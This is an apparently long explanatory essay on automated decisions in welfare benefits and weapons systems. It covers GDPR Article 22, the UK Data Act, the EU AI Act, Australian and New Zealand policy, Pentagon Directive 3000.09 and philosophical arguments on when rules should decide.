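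There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. If an agency publishes the exact rules it uses to select claims for a fraud check, dishonest people can avoid being selected. Publishing a budget formula might also tempt some people to exaggerate their needs. But an assessor can check people's answers, and the formula determines what the state owes them, so someone who can't see it is in much the same position as someone who isn't allowed to read the law.

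### What happens to cases without evidence?

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, compared the results of 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. The cases cover benefits as well as employment, housing, credit, policing and other fields, and many involve learned models. Stewart found them by searching legal databases, the enforcement records of American regulators, academic surveys, journalism and the case lists of campaign groups. He included a case if an algorithm played a material part in a decision that harmed identified people, those people formally challenged it, and the case had a documented outcome or enough history to classify it.

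He then recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. "Full" access meant the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access could mean seeing only the outputs or a visible pattern in them. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to, for example, a favourable judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

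| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The other 48 cases were still in progress. Of the eight challenges that failed despite access to evidence, six concerned internet platforms. The challengers in those six had plenty of evidence, but Stewart says the platforms had legal immunity. He also found four cases where people received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

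These figures probably exaggerate how much access to evidence helps. Lawyers often decline cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and doesn't claim that access caused the successes.

The coding raises further doubts. Stewart classified all the cases himself, and nobody else checked his judgment. When he re-coded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access for 47. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. A lawyer with a specific claim is more likely to win anyway, so the link between access and winning comes partly from how he defined access.

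The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Three failed cases had access to evidence according to the text, but had none according to the appendix. By the appendix's count, one of 14 challenges without access succeeded, instead of one of 11. Three of the 13 that failed were challenges to Uber or Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements, which keep a dispute out of court however good the evidence is.

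Among the benefits cases, Stewart records full access and success for Robodebt, *Bauserman*, *K.W.* and the Arkansas home-care case, and no access and failure for an early challenge to Indiana's automated system. But the Robodebt entry refers to a Royal Commission that obtained over 958,000 documents from the government, which a student disputing a debt of A$2,000 could not do.

Stewart proposes a cheaper way for people to get evidence before they go to court. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system, where she could change up to 50 inputs and see how the result changes. Keller could remove the 400-euro deposit, see the refusal turn into an approval, and conclude that the program had counted her brother's repayment as income. Nobody has yet shown that claimants would use such a right, or win more often because of it. With a hand-written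 rule, Keller would not need the test if the agency published the sentence "we count every deposit as income".

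## What do laws and military directives require of humans?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is one of Europe's main restrictions on automated decisions. It covers decisions that a computer makes alone, so it wouldn't have applied if an official had properly considered Ana Keller's bank statement before refusing her claim. Because it applies to hand-written rules as well as learned models, Keller could rely on it without showing that the benefits program is artificial intelligence.

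Armed forces and governments also promise human judgment or control over weapons. These promises often require less of the person involved, and hardly anyone outside the government concerned can enforce them.

### Article 22, clause by clause

The first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that this right applies only if three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Keller's overnight refusal meets all three.

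Lawyers used to disagree about whether a person had to invoke this right. The court ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains.

The second paragraph makes three exceptions. An organisation may let a computer decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will normally need the second exception. Consent would be hard to defend, because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

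Under the third paragraph, people whose cases fall under the contract or consent exception have at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph doesn't mention decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that an authorising law must include at least the same three rights, as well as measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

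Keller could use all of these rights after the refusal. With a suitable law in place, the agency could still send the refusal overnight without anyone reading her file, as long as an official considered her case when she asked.

The fourth paragraph allows a computer to base a decision on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An agency therefore needs a stronger legal basis to automate a disability benefit than to automate a simple income test.

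Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about these decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the court confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and the result, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. An explanation to Keller should include the fact that the program counts every deposit as income.

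It is less clear how specific an authorising law has to be. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, a legal study, uses the example of Sweden, where a rule-based system decides about 65 to 71 per cent of parental benefit cases without an official. Sweden's general law on public administration permits automated decisions and applies the same safeguards to them as to decisions by officials. The study concludes that the law, possibly together with other laws, must make clear which personal data the agency will process and what safeguards apply, so a general permission like Sweden's isn't enough by itself. The law needn't mention the GDPR, and an older law may be sufficient.

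An agency also can't simply argue that officials cost too much. The same study notes that, according to the CJEU, a lack of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights.

### When a score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

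If that argument had succeeded, OQ could have been left with no explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU therefore ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that requested the ruling had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU didn't set a percentage for strong reliance. It also didn't rule that SCHUFA's scoring was illegal, since one of the exceptions might still apply. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated how companies used scores but not how SCHUFA produced them.

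This reasoning could apply to some advisory systems. In Keller's second office, a program recommends a refusal and an official accepts or rejects it. If the official accepts nearly every recommendation, the program may be making the decision in the court's sense. But the court was particularly concerned about a gap between companies, whereas the program and the official belong to the same agency, which could explain both their parts in the decision.

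A high rate of agreement with the program doesn't show whether officials really decide, because the program may be right most of the time. An agency that wants to show that they do would need other evidence, such as how long officials spend on a case and whether they can obtain information that the program lacks.

### Uber's 825 million euro fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rules on automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this.

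A rule like this can be very simple, such as "suspend any driver whose average rating falls below a set figure," but its effect is significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention."

Uber disputes part of this. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine amounts to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the case also covers drivers suspended for suspected fraud and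 spans 2018 to 2022. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. It came to almost 2 per cent of worldwide turnover in 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Reuters notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines.

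According to the National Law Review, a business is unlikely to solve the problem with a nominal review or routine approval. The reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. Researchers recommend some of the same conditions for making human review effective.

### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The new provisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The UK's data protection regulator describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

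Organisations in Britain no longer have to fit every automated decision into one of three exceptions. They need a lawful reason to process the data, as for any other use. They must also tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health information, so the change affects disability benefits less than income tests.

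Mills & Reeve point out that companies can now base automated decisions on their "legitimate interests". Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks, so the change makes little difference to a welfare office. The firm also warns that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in Britain.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is clearer than Article 22 because it rules out the argument that any human click is enough involvement. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful", and it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to require a proper review of each file, or to accept a very brief one.

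The intelligence services have a much weaker test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it. Police and other law enforcement bodies have to meet the "meaningful" test, but they can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if a person properly reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

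The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the regulator's draft assessment of its new guidance, reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming.

The British approach relies more on people challenging decisions, which may be reasonable when a decision is minor and reversible. But most people who received letters in the Robodebt pilots didn't respond, and a right to reply is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the letter or never sees it.

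### A gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act could impose heavier duties on a program that advises officials than on one that replaces them. Suppose one benefits office uses a learned model to score claims, and an official considers the score before deciding. Another office uses hand-written rules to refuse claims overnight, without an official's review. The first system is high-risk under the Act. Its supplier must test it, document it and design it for human oversight, and the agency must assign competent people to oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.

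These requirements may not apply to the second system, because the Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its introductory text excludes systems that carry out operations automatically based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

This doesn't exclude every rule-based system. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include expert systems that reason from knowledge written down by specialists, and cite early medical diagnosis programs as an example. MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI. The guidelines leave out basic data processing that follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. Keller's program adds up deposits and compares the total with a ceiling, so it probably wouldn't count as AI.

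Many benefits systems fall between these examples. The British Nationality Act program reasoned much as MYCIN did, and it might well count. If a programmer wrote the same rules in ordinary code, the agency could argue that the program only carries out instructions, even though a claimant would get the same decision from either version. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which systems count.

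The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, because without it the Act might cover spreadsheets, payroll software and perhaps Portugal's online benefit calculators. The Act's drafters were mainly worried about systems whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Robodebt and MiDAS show that predictable rules can also do great harm, so the technique a benefits system uses is a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

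The GDPR partly fills the gap, because Article 22 covers the overnight refusals whether or not the program is AI. It may not cover the learned model that advises an official if the official makes a real decision. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* compares these two types of system for this reason. But Article 22 doesn't impose the AI Act's detailed duties on a system's supplier, so a hand-coded system that decides by itself could reach the public with less testing and documentation than a learned model that only gives advice.

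The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for benefits systems, so neither office has to meet them yet. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

### Australia's promised framework

Australia has no general law corresponding to Article 22, although it has had some of the best-known failures of automated decision-making. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, advises departments on automated decisions. It requires express legislative authority before a computer can make a decision under a statute. A bill that gives this authority should also name, by position, the person ultimately responsible for the decision.

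That person, usually a minister or the head of an agency, doesn't have to look at individual cases, so the requirement doesn't put a human in the loop.

The note advises more caution about decisions that require judgment, such as whether somebody has made reasonable efforts. It tells departments to seek legal advice first, because a computer may apply fixed criteria where the law requires an official to consider the individual case. This is roughly what happened when Australia's payment cancellations continued after "must" became "may" in the law. The note is only guidance for people preparing legislation, and it says it isn't official policy.

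Parliament can authorise computers to make such judgments. The government's 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme provided for computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

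The public often can't tell where agencies use automation. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published its policies on how it used the technology.

In July 2026 the government assigned the attorney-general to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Three years earlier, the Royal Commission into Robodebt had recommended such a framework and a body to monitor the systems. The government accepted both recommendations, but the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that it had carried out neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

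Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes three main requirements of the bill she introduced on 7 September. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people the power to override high-risk ones, and offer a fast review. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine cases faster and more consistently than officials. Her bill is unlikely to pass without the support of the Labor government, which has a majority in the lower house. The separate bill to restore aged care assessors' override power passed the Senate and then faced the same majority.

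### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, such as missile batteries. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

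The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. American officials have told other governments that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. In their view, a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon. A ship's captain makes such a decision when she switches a Phalanx gun to automatic because missiles may be on the way, even though the gun then selects its targets without her.

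This flexibility is useful when there are only ten seconds to stop a missile, but it also makes the standard easy to meet. Commanders of the Patriot batteries in Iraq chose automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and someone could argue that this choice was the appropriate human judgment, even though the crews' poor training and the system's broad criteria would have made that judgment unreliable.

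Other, more specific parts of the directive require the armed forces to test weapons under realistic conditions, train the people who use them and have lawyers review the weapons. Operators must also have displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. That last requirement addresses the kind of confusion that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death in 2003.

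Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain types, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary of defense to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any change.

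### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines.

A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate required it to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". American officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control". The difference matters because a commander exercises judgment when she releases a weapon into an area, but she may have little control over it once it starts choosing targets.

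The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed firmer limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For all others, it would restrict the targets, the area and length of operation, and the situations in which armed forces use them, and it would require that a human supervisor be able to intervene. These restrictions can protect civilians even when the supervisor doesn't notice a mistake in time. A gun that can fire only at fast objects approaching a warship, for example, is less dangerous to civilians than one that moves around a city for a week, even if both have an operator watching.

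The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Unlike the EU's AI Act, this definition covers learned models and hand-written rules equally, so an old gun that runs on if-then rules can qualify.

The experts decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, and in December 2024 it supported further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But its resolutions don't bind states. Even a new protocol to the treaty would bind only the countries that accepted it, which might not include those with the most advanced weapons.

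In the meantime, existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions to avoid harming civilians, whatever software they use. It doesn't require a human to approve every shot.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

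The 2022 promise is broader than the Biden–Xi commitment because it also covers the information leaders receive. A country could keep the Biden–Xi commitment while using software to analyse warnings and generate the report to the president that an attack was under way, as long as the president made the final decision. Under the 2022 promise, people would also need some part in critical steps before that decision. But officers helped evaluate both of NORAD's best-known false alarms, so the promise mainly preserves an existing check.

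The Soviet Perimeter system might also have met the narrower commitment, because officers reportedly had to take the final step, even if they couldn't check the computer's output.

Neither statement provides for inspections or penalties. Even countries that trusted each other would find it hard to verify compliance, because governments keep their launch procedures secret and can change software without any outward sign.

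### Would a five-second approval be enough?

Imagine a person who has the power to reject a system's output but spends five seconds on each case and nearly always approves. The texts differ sharply on whether that is enough:

| Text | Human role required | Is the five-second approval enough? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A real decision by a person, unless an exception applies | Probably not | Data protection authorities, courts and the people affected |
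| UK Act, general rule | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards afterwards | Doubtful, but a minister can define the term | The data protection regulator, courts and the people affected |
| UK Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Apparently yes | The data protection regulator and courts, with exemptions for national security |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight by people who can understand and override the system | Probably not | National regulators, from December 2027 |
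| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Possibly, if the threat allows no more time | The Pentagon |
| Biden–Xi statement | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The statement sets no minimum | Nobody |

Even under the GDPR, enforcement is slow. In 2020, a French human rights group complained to CNIL on behalf of Uber's drivers about events that had begun in 2018. The fine came in 2026, and the appeal could take years. A driver who lost his account in 2018 has had to find other work, and the fine doesn't compensate him. Reuters reports that a digital rights group is preparing a separate lawsuit to seek compensation.

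Victims of a military system usually have even less chance of a remedy. Directive 3000.09 gives them no right to sue, and foreign families generally have to rely on their own government to take up the case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but a 1996 settlement ended the case before the court ruled on who was responsible.

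## When is it right to let rules decide?

A law can permit an agency to automate a decision that would be better left to its officials. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about which decisions those are. Two examples make their answers easier to compare.

The first example is a routine child payment, a fixed weekly sum for each child under 16 in a household that receives a low-income benefit. The state has the children's ages and the household's benefit status on record. The second is a care budget for Daniel Moss, an invented man of 30 with cerebral palsy who needs help to wash, dress and eat. An assessment form records what he can do for himself but has no question about his mother, who provides half his care and is waiting for a hip operation.

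### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Its users believed it was intelligent, which worried him. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if they could do them. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer could make judicial or psychiatric decisions and might get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He added that because nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

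The argument about unacceptable bases, unlike the one about wisdom, would still hold if somebody built a wise computer. Weizenbaum seems to have meant this more lasting claim. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he wrote that some acts of thought should be for humans only, "however intelligent machines may be made to be".

Deciding who gets the child payment doesn't take wisdom, because a clerk who compares a birth date with an age limit is already calculating. Weizenbaum's argument therefore gives no reason to keep a person in that role. In Moss's case, somebody has to notice his mother's situation and decide how much it should count. But a legislature can turn almost any decision into a calculation by writing a formula, as the Dutch parliament did with student grants, and Weizenbaum's argument doesn't settle when a legislature should do this. The Dutch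 formula replaced the judgement of officials, which hadn't always been wise.

### Competence, values and the power to take back control

Three years later, the philosopher James Moor answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He argued that only evidence can settle how well a computer makes a given kind of decision. He pointed out that computers never have bacterial infections but may still be very good at making decisions about them.

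The evidence Moor wanted depended on the task. If each decision turns out clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, a long enough record suffices. If people disagree about what is right, as with a professor's grades, the reasons for each decision matter more. He cited MYCIN as a program that could give such reasons.

He also rejected three tempting rules: that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, that people make better, or that people can't override. To counter the third, he imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduce road deaths, except when people override them and the accident rate soars. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing the override. The only decisions he would never leave to computers are those about our basic goals and values and the priorities among them.

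By Moor's standard, an agency can automate the child payment once it has checked enough results against reliable records. Moss's budget has no known correct figure to check against, so the agency would need to see good reasons for the figure, but a rule trace shows only which rules the system applied. The budget also involves priorities, since a formula that allows an hour a day for washing and no time for leaving the house treats being clean as more important than seeing other people.

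Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep values out of a computer's decisions, because the two are intertwined. Moor could reply that when people write the rules, people still choose the values. That reply is less convincing when a formula takes its weights from past records, as Idaho's did for care budgets, because its priorities then come from whatever officials happened to fund before.

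In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) allows people to defer to an expert, whether human or computer, as long as they keep "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be prepared to withdraw its authority. On this view, passengers in Moor's cars can do without a steering wheel if a regulator can still take the cars off the road.

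For the child payment, an agency could meet Kuflik's condition by checking a sample of awards each year and keeping the ability to return to manual processing. For Moss, it would also need people who can assess care needs without the formula. Kuflik warned that when people lose touch with the human experience behind a program, they become more fallible. An agency that has dismissed its assessors can still withdraw the formula, but has nothing to replace it with. Periodic review may also come too late for Moss if the formula cuts his hours in March and the agency checks it in December.

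### Is there a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is about machine learning, but much of its argument also applies to hand-written rules. Huq observes that no decision is purely a machine's, since people design the system, choose its data and maintain it. A right to a human decision must therefore require a person to act after the computer has processed the particular case, not only when the system is built.

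Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- People might decide more accurately than machines.
- The person affected might need to take part and hear reasons.
- A machine might fail to reason properly or treat people as individuals.
- Automated decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

Huq finds that none of these supports a general right. People also make errors, and their errors may be harder to correct than a machine's. Officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese quotes Huq's argument that a machine may respect a person's dignity better than an official who judges her in a hurry or dislikes her.

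Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, with protections for due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines out of morally charged judgements and out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict.

A parent may well prefer a computer that checks two records to an official who questions her about her poverty. Moss's case is harder to classify, because Huq includes welfare decisions among those that machines can plausibly make, but deciding how much help a disabled man can expect from his mother is also a moral judgement. If officials granted too few hours in the past and the agency calibrates a formula to those hours, the formula may also grant too few.

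### What rules do better

Rules can correct faults in human decisions. Australian veterans' offices accepted very different shares of similar claims, and people commonly favour their own group. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, cites a meta-analysis that put this bias at about a third of a standard deviation. The figure doesn't show how much benefits officials favour their own group, but a rule that checks only a child's age and the household's benefits can't favour applicants for resembling the official.

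A computer can also pay people who never apply. In Scotland, families who receive Scottish Child Payment and meet the other criteria automatically get two further grants, one for early learning and one for school age, unless they have opted out. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* describes the procedure but doesn't give take-up figures. The procedure very likely increases take-up, since a parent who has never heard of the grants can still receive them.

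These advantages are greatest when the computer can check the legal criterion directly, such as a child's age. Poverty is harder to check in a country without good income records. Nowak reports that Togo's Novissi programme used a machine-learning model and mobile-phone data to look for the poorest 29 per cent of people. In a rural evaluation, the model missed 53 per cent of the people it should have reached. But the government's options for choosing people by area would have missed 55 to 67 per cent, so rejecting the model for its errors could have left more poor people without aid.

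Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what people can quantify, which changes the decision. This hardly affects the child payment, because it already depended on a date and a benefit record. It could turn Moss's assessment from a question about how he can live into one about his score on a form.

### Does someone have to be present?

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that governments can't legitimately delegate some decisions to a computer, however good it is. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say each requires "a human agent constitutively present in the act of deciding", and that supervising the system or reviewing its results afterwards isn't enough.

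Weizenbaum's argument depended on what computers lack. Engin and colleagues leave open how well a computer could decide, but argue that it can't bear responsibility for the result. They also think better systems make the problem worse, because the more often a computer is right, the harder it becomes for an official to justify disagreeing with it, until she has in effect delegated the decision to it.

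One objection is that whoever wrote the rules has already decided. This is true of the child payment, because Parliament decided that every child in a certain position should get the money, and the computer only has to find those children. Engin and colleagues reply that they mean decisions that prior rules can't adequately specify. A person who writes a rule hasn't decided a case she never anticipated. This reply fits Moss's case well, because the people who wrote the formula never considered what should happen if his mother needed an operation.

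But the reply doesn't cover everything on their list. A speeding fine is coercive, yet Dutch law fixes the offence and the amount in advance. Their criteria seem to require a person to be present for each fine, but they don't explain why in their reply. The argument is more convincing if it applies only to important decisions that also depend on facts or values the rules may have missed.

Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is a different one, that well-designed systems can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these advantages improve what the system does, but reply that they don't make anyone answerable for it. Moss might still prefer the right budget from a formula to the wrong one from an official he can name. Accountability is valuable partly because it gives people a reason to prevent and correct mistakes, and inspection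 and appeals can also help with this.

Having an official involved also achieves little by itself. The Australian official whose decision was "to run the algorithm" was involved, and someone still received too little care. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* adds that a computer interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people detach themselves from the harm they do. To decide Moss's budget in any useful sense, an official has to know his circumstances and be able to change the figure.

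### Letting the computer grant but not refuse

Social Security Scotland automates decisions only when the outcome favours the claimant. When a parent applies for Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the criteria and makes the award if the parent meets them. Otherwise, a caseworker assesses the application. Under this arrangement, the faulty deposit rule would have sent Ana Keller's file to an official, who could have telephoned her, instead of producing an overnight refusal.

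The agency can still save a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the computer approves 8,500, and each manual assessment takes half an hour. Caseworkers then spend 750 hours on the remaining 1,500 applications instead of 5,000 hours on all of them.

The computer can still make wrong awards without anyone checking, and a family may later have to repay the money. People can also miss out without being formally refused. If a family isn't receiving Scottish Child Payment, the computer takes no further action on the two extra grants, and a caseworker considers the family's case only if the family applies.

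One-sided automation works less well when the decision is about an amount. If Moss needs 56 hours of care a week and the computer grants 32, the agency could call that a favourable decision. A safer version would let the computer renew or increase his hours but send any reduction to an assessor.

Nowak proposes a related rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may put people in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The evidence for it is thin, because Nowak tested the model on an artificial population whose preferences he had set in advance and hasn't trained it on real data. A queue can also amount to a refusal. If there is money for 1,000 households and 1,500 are waiting, the last 500 get nothing even though nobody has rejected them. The agency therefore has to set a deadline for reviewing each case and admit when the money has run out.

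### New Zealand's standard

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which handles benefits, sets conditions on automated decisions but doesn't restrict them to favourable outcomes. *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*, which the ministry last reviewed in 2026, covers automated decisions about people's support, obligations and sanctions. It applies to both hand-written rules and learned models, so it avoids the gap in the EU's AI Act.

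Before launch, the ministry must assess a system's accuracy and reliability to ensure, as far as possible, that it "will not deny clients their correct entitlement". It must also check for bias. If it can't remove or sufficiently reduce the bias, a person has to be substantially involved in the decision. The ministry must tell each person affected who is accountable and how to appeal. After launch, it must monitor the system regularly and review its compliance at least every three years.

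A person must handle any appeal and have the power to correct the decision and look beyond the part the computer handled. In Keller's case, a reviewer could ask whether the 400 euros was income, rather than just reread the income field.

The New Zealand standard has weak points. The ministry's chief executive can approve exceptions, and the official in charge of a process may accept the legal risks of automating a discretionary decision instead of removing them. The standard also requires automated decisions to be lawful, but letting officials accept legal risks is still dangerous. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt after lawyers had warned them about income averaging. The standard lists duties rather than results, so it doesn't show how many wrong refusals it has prevented.

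### Tests, overrides and appeals

According to a summary of the paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, agencies should, with some exceptions, keep algorithms out of high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly "better than human". An agency could test the child payment by running the program on last year's applications and investigating every case where it disagreed with the official. The same test would reveal much less about care budgets. If an assessor gave Moss 40 hours and the formula gives him 32, the difference doesn't show which figure is right. The agency would have to find out how people manage on the hours they receive. It would also have to test the version it plans to use, which didn't happen in Australia's aged-care trials.

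The child payment hardly needs an override, because an official has no power to pay it for a 17-year-old. Moss needs one, and the assessor must be able to use it for a reason that isn't on the form. The agency could have a second assessor check a sample of the overrides to prevent the old inconsistencies from returning. Overrides can also reveal gaps in the rules. If assessors keep raising the budgets of people whose carers are ill, the form probably needs a question about carers.

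An appeal protects Moss much better if he keeps his old budget until the appeal is decided. Otherwise, if the formula cuts his care from 56 hours a week to 32 and the appeal takes ten weeks, he would lose 240 hours of care that nobody can give him afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state stopped a person's welfare payments. The New Zealand standard doesn't specify whether an appeal suspends the decision. Suspending a correct cut costs money, and suspension doesn't help a new applicant, who has no earlier payment to continue.

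Appeals can also make a system less accurate. In an example from Psyche, wealthy parents appeal against their children's low but correct grades and persuade fallible officials to raise them. The article therefore recommends reviewing the performance of the whole system as well as individual cases.

An agency can meet these conditions fairly cheaply for the child payment, so letting rules decide is reasonable and probably better than making every parent wait for an official. The formula could suggest a budget for Moss, but an assessor should set the final amount, especially if the suggestion would reduce his current care.

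### Which conditions work for weapons?

A person killed by a weapon can't appeal, so military safeguards have to work before the weapon is fired. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls a minimum rule that Weizenbaum gave computer scientists: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". If a crew may not fire at an aircraft without first trying to identify it, software must not be used to do so either. The rule excludes some uses but doesn't settle whether a computer may fire when a person lawfully could.

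Testing before use carries over to military systems, provided the tests include friendly and civilian aircraft as well as missiles. In 1979, Moor already worried that people might deceive themselves or others about the competence of computers involved in nuclear launch decisions. An override also carries over when there is time to use it.

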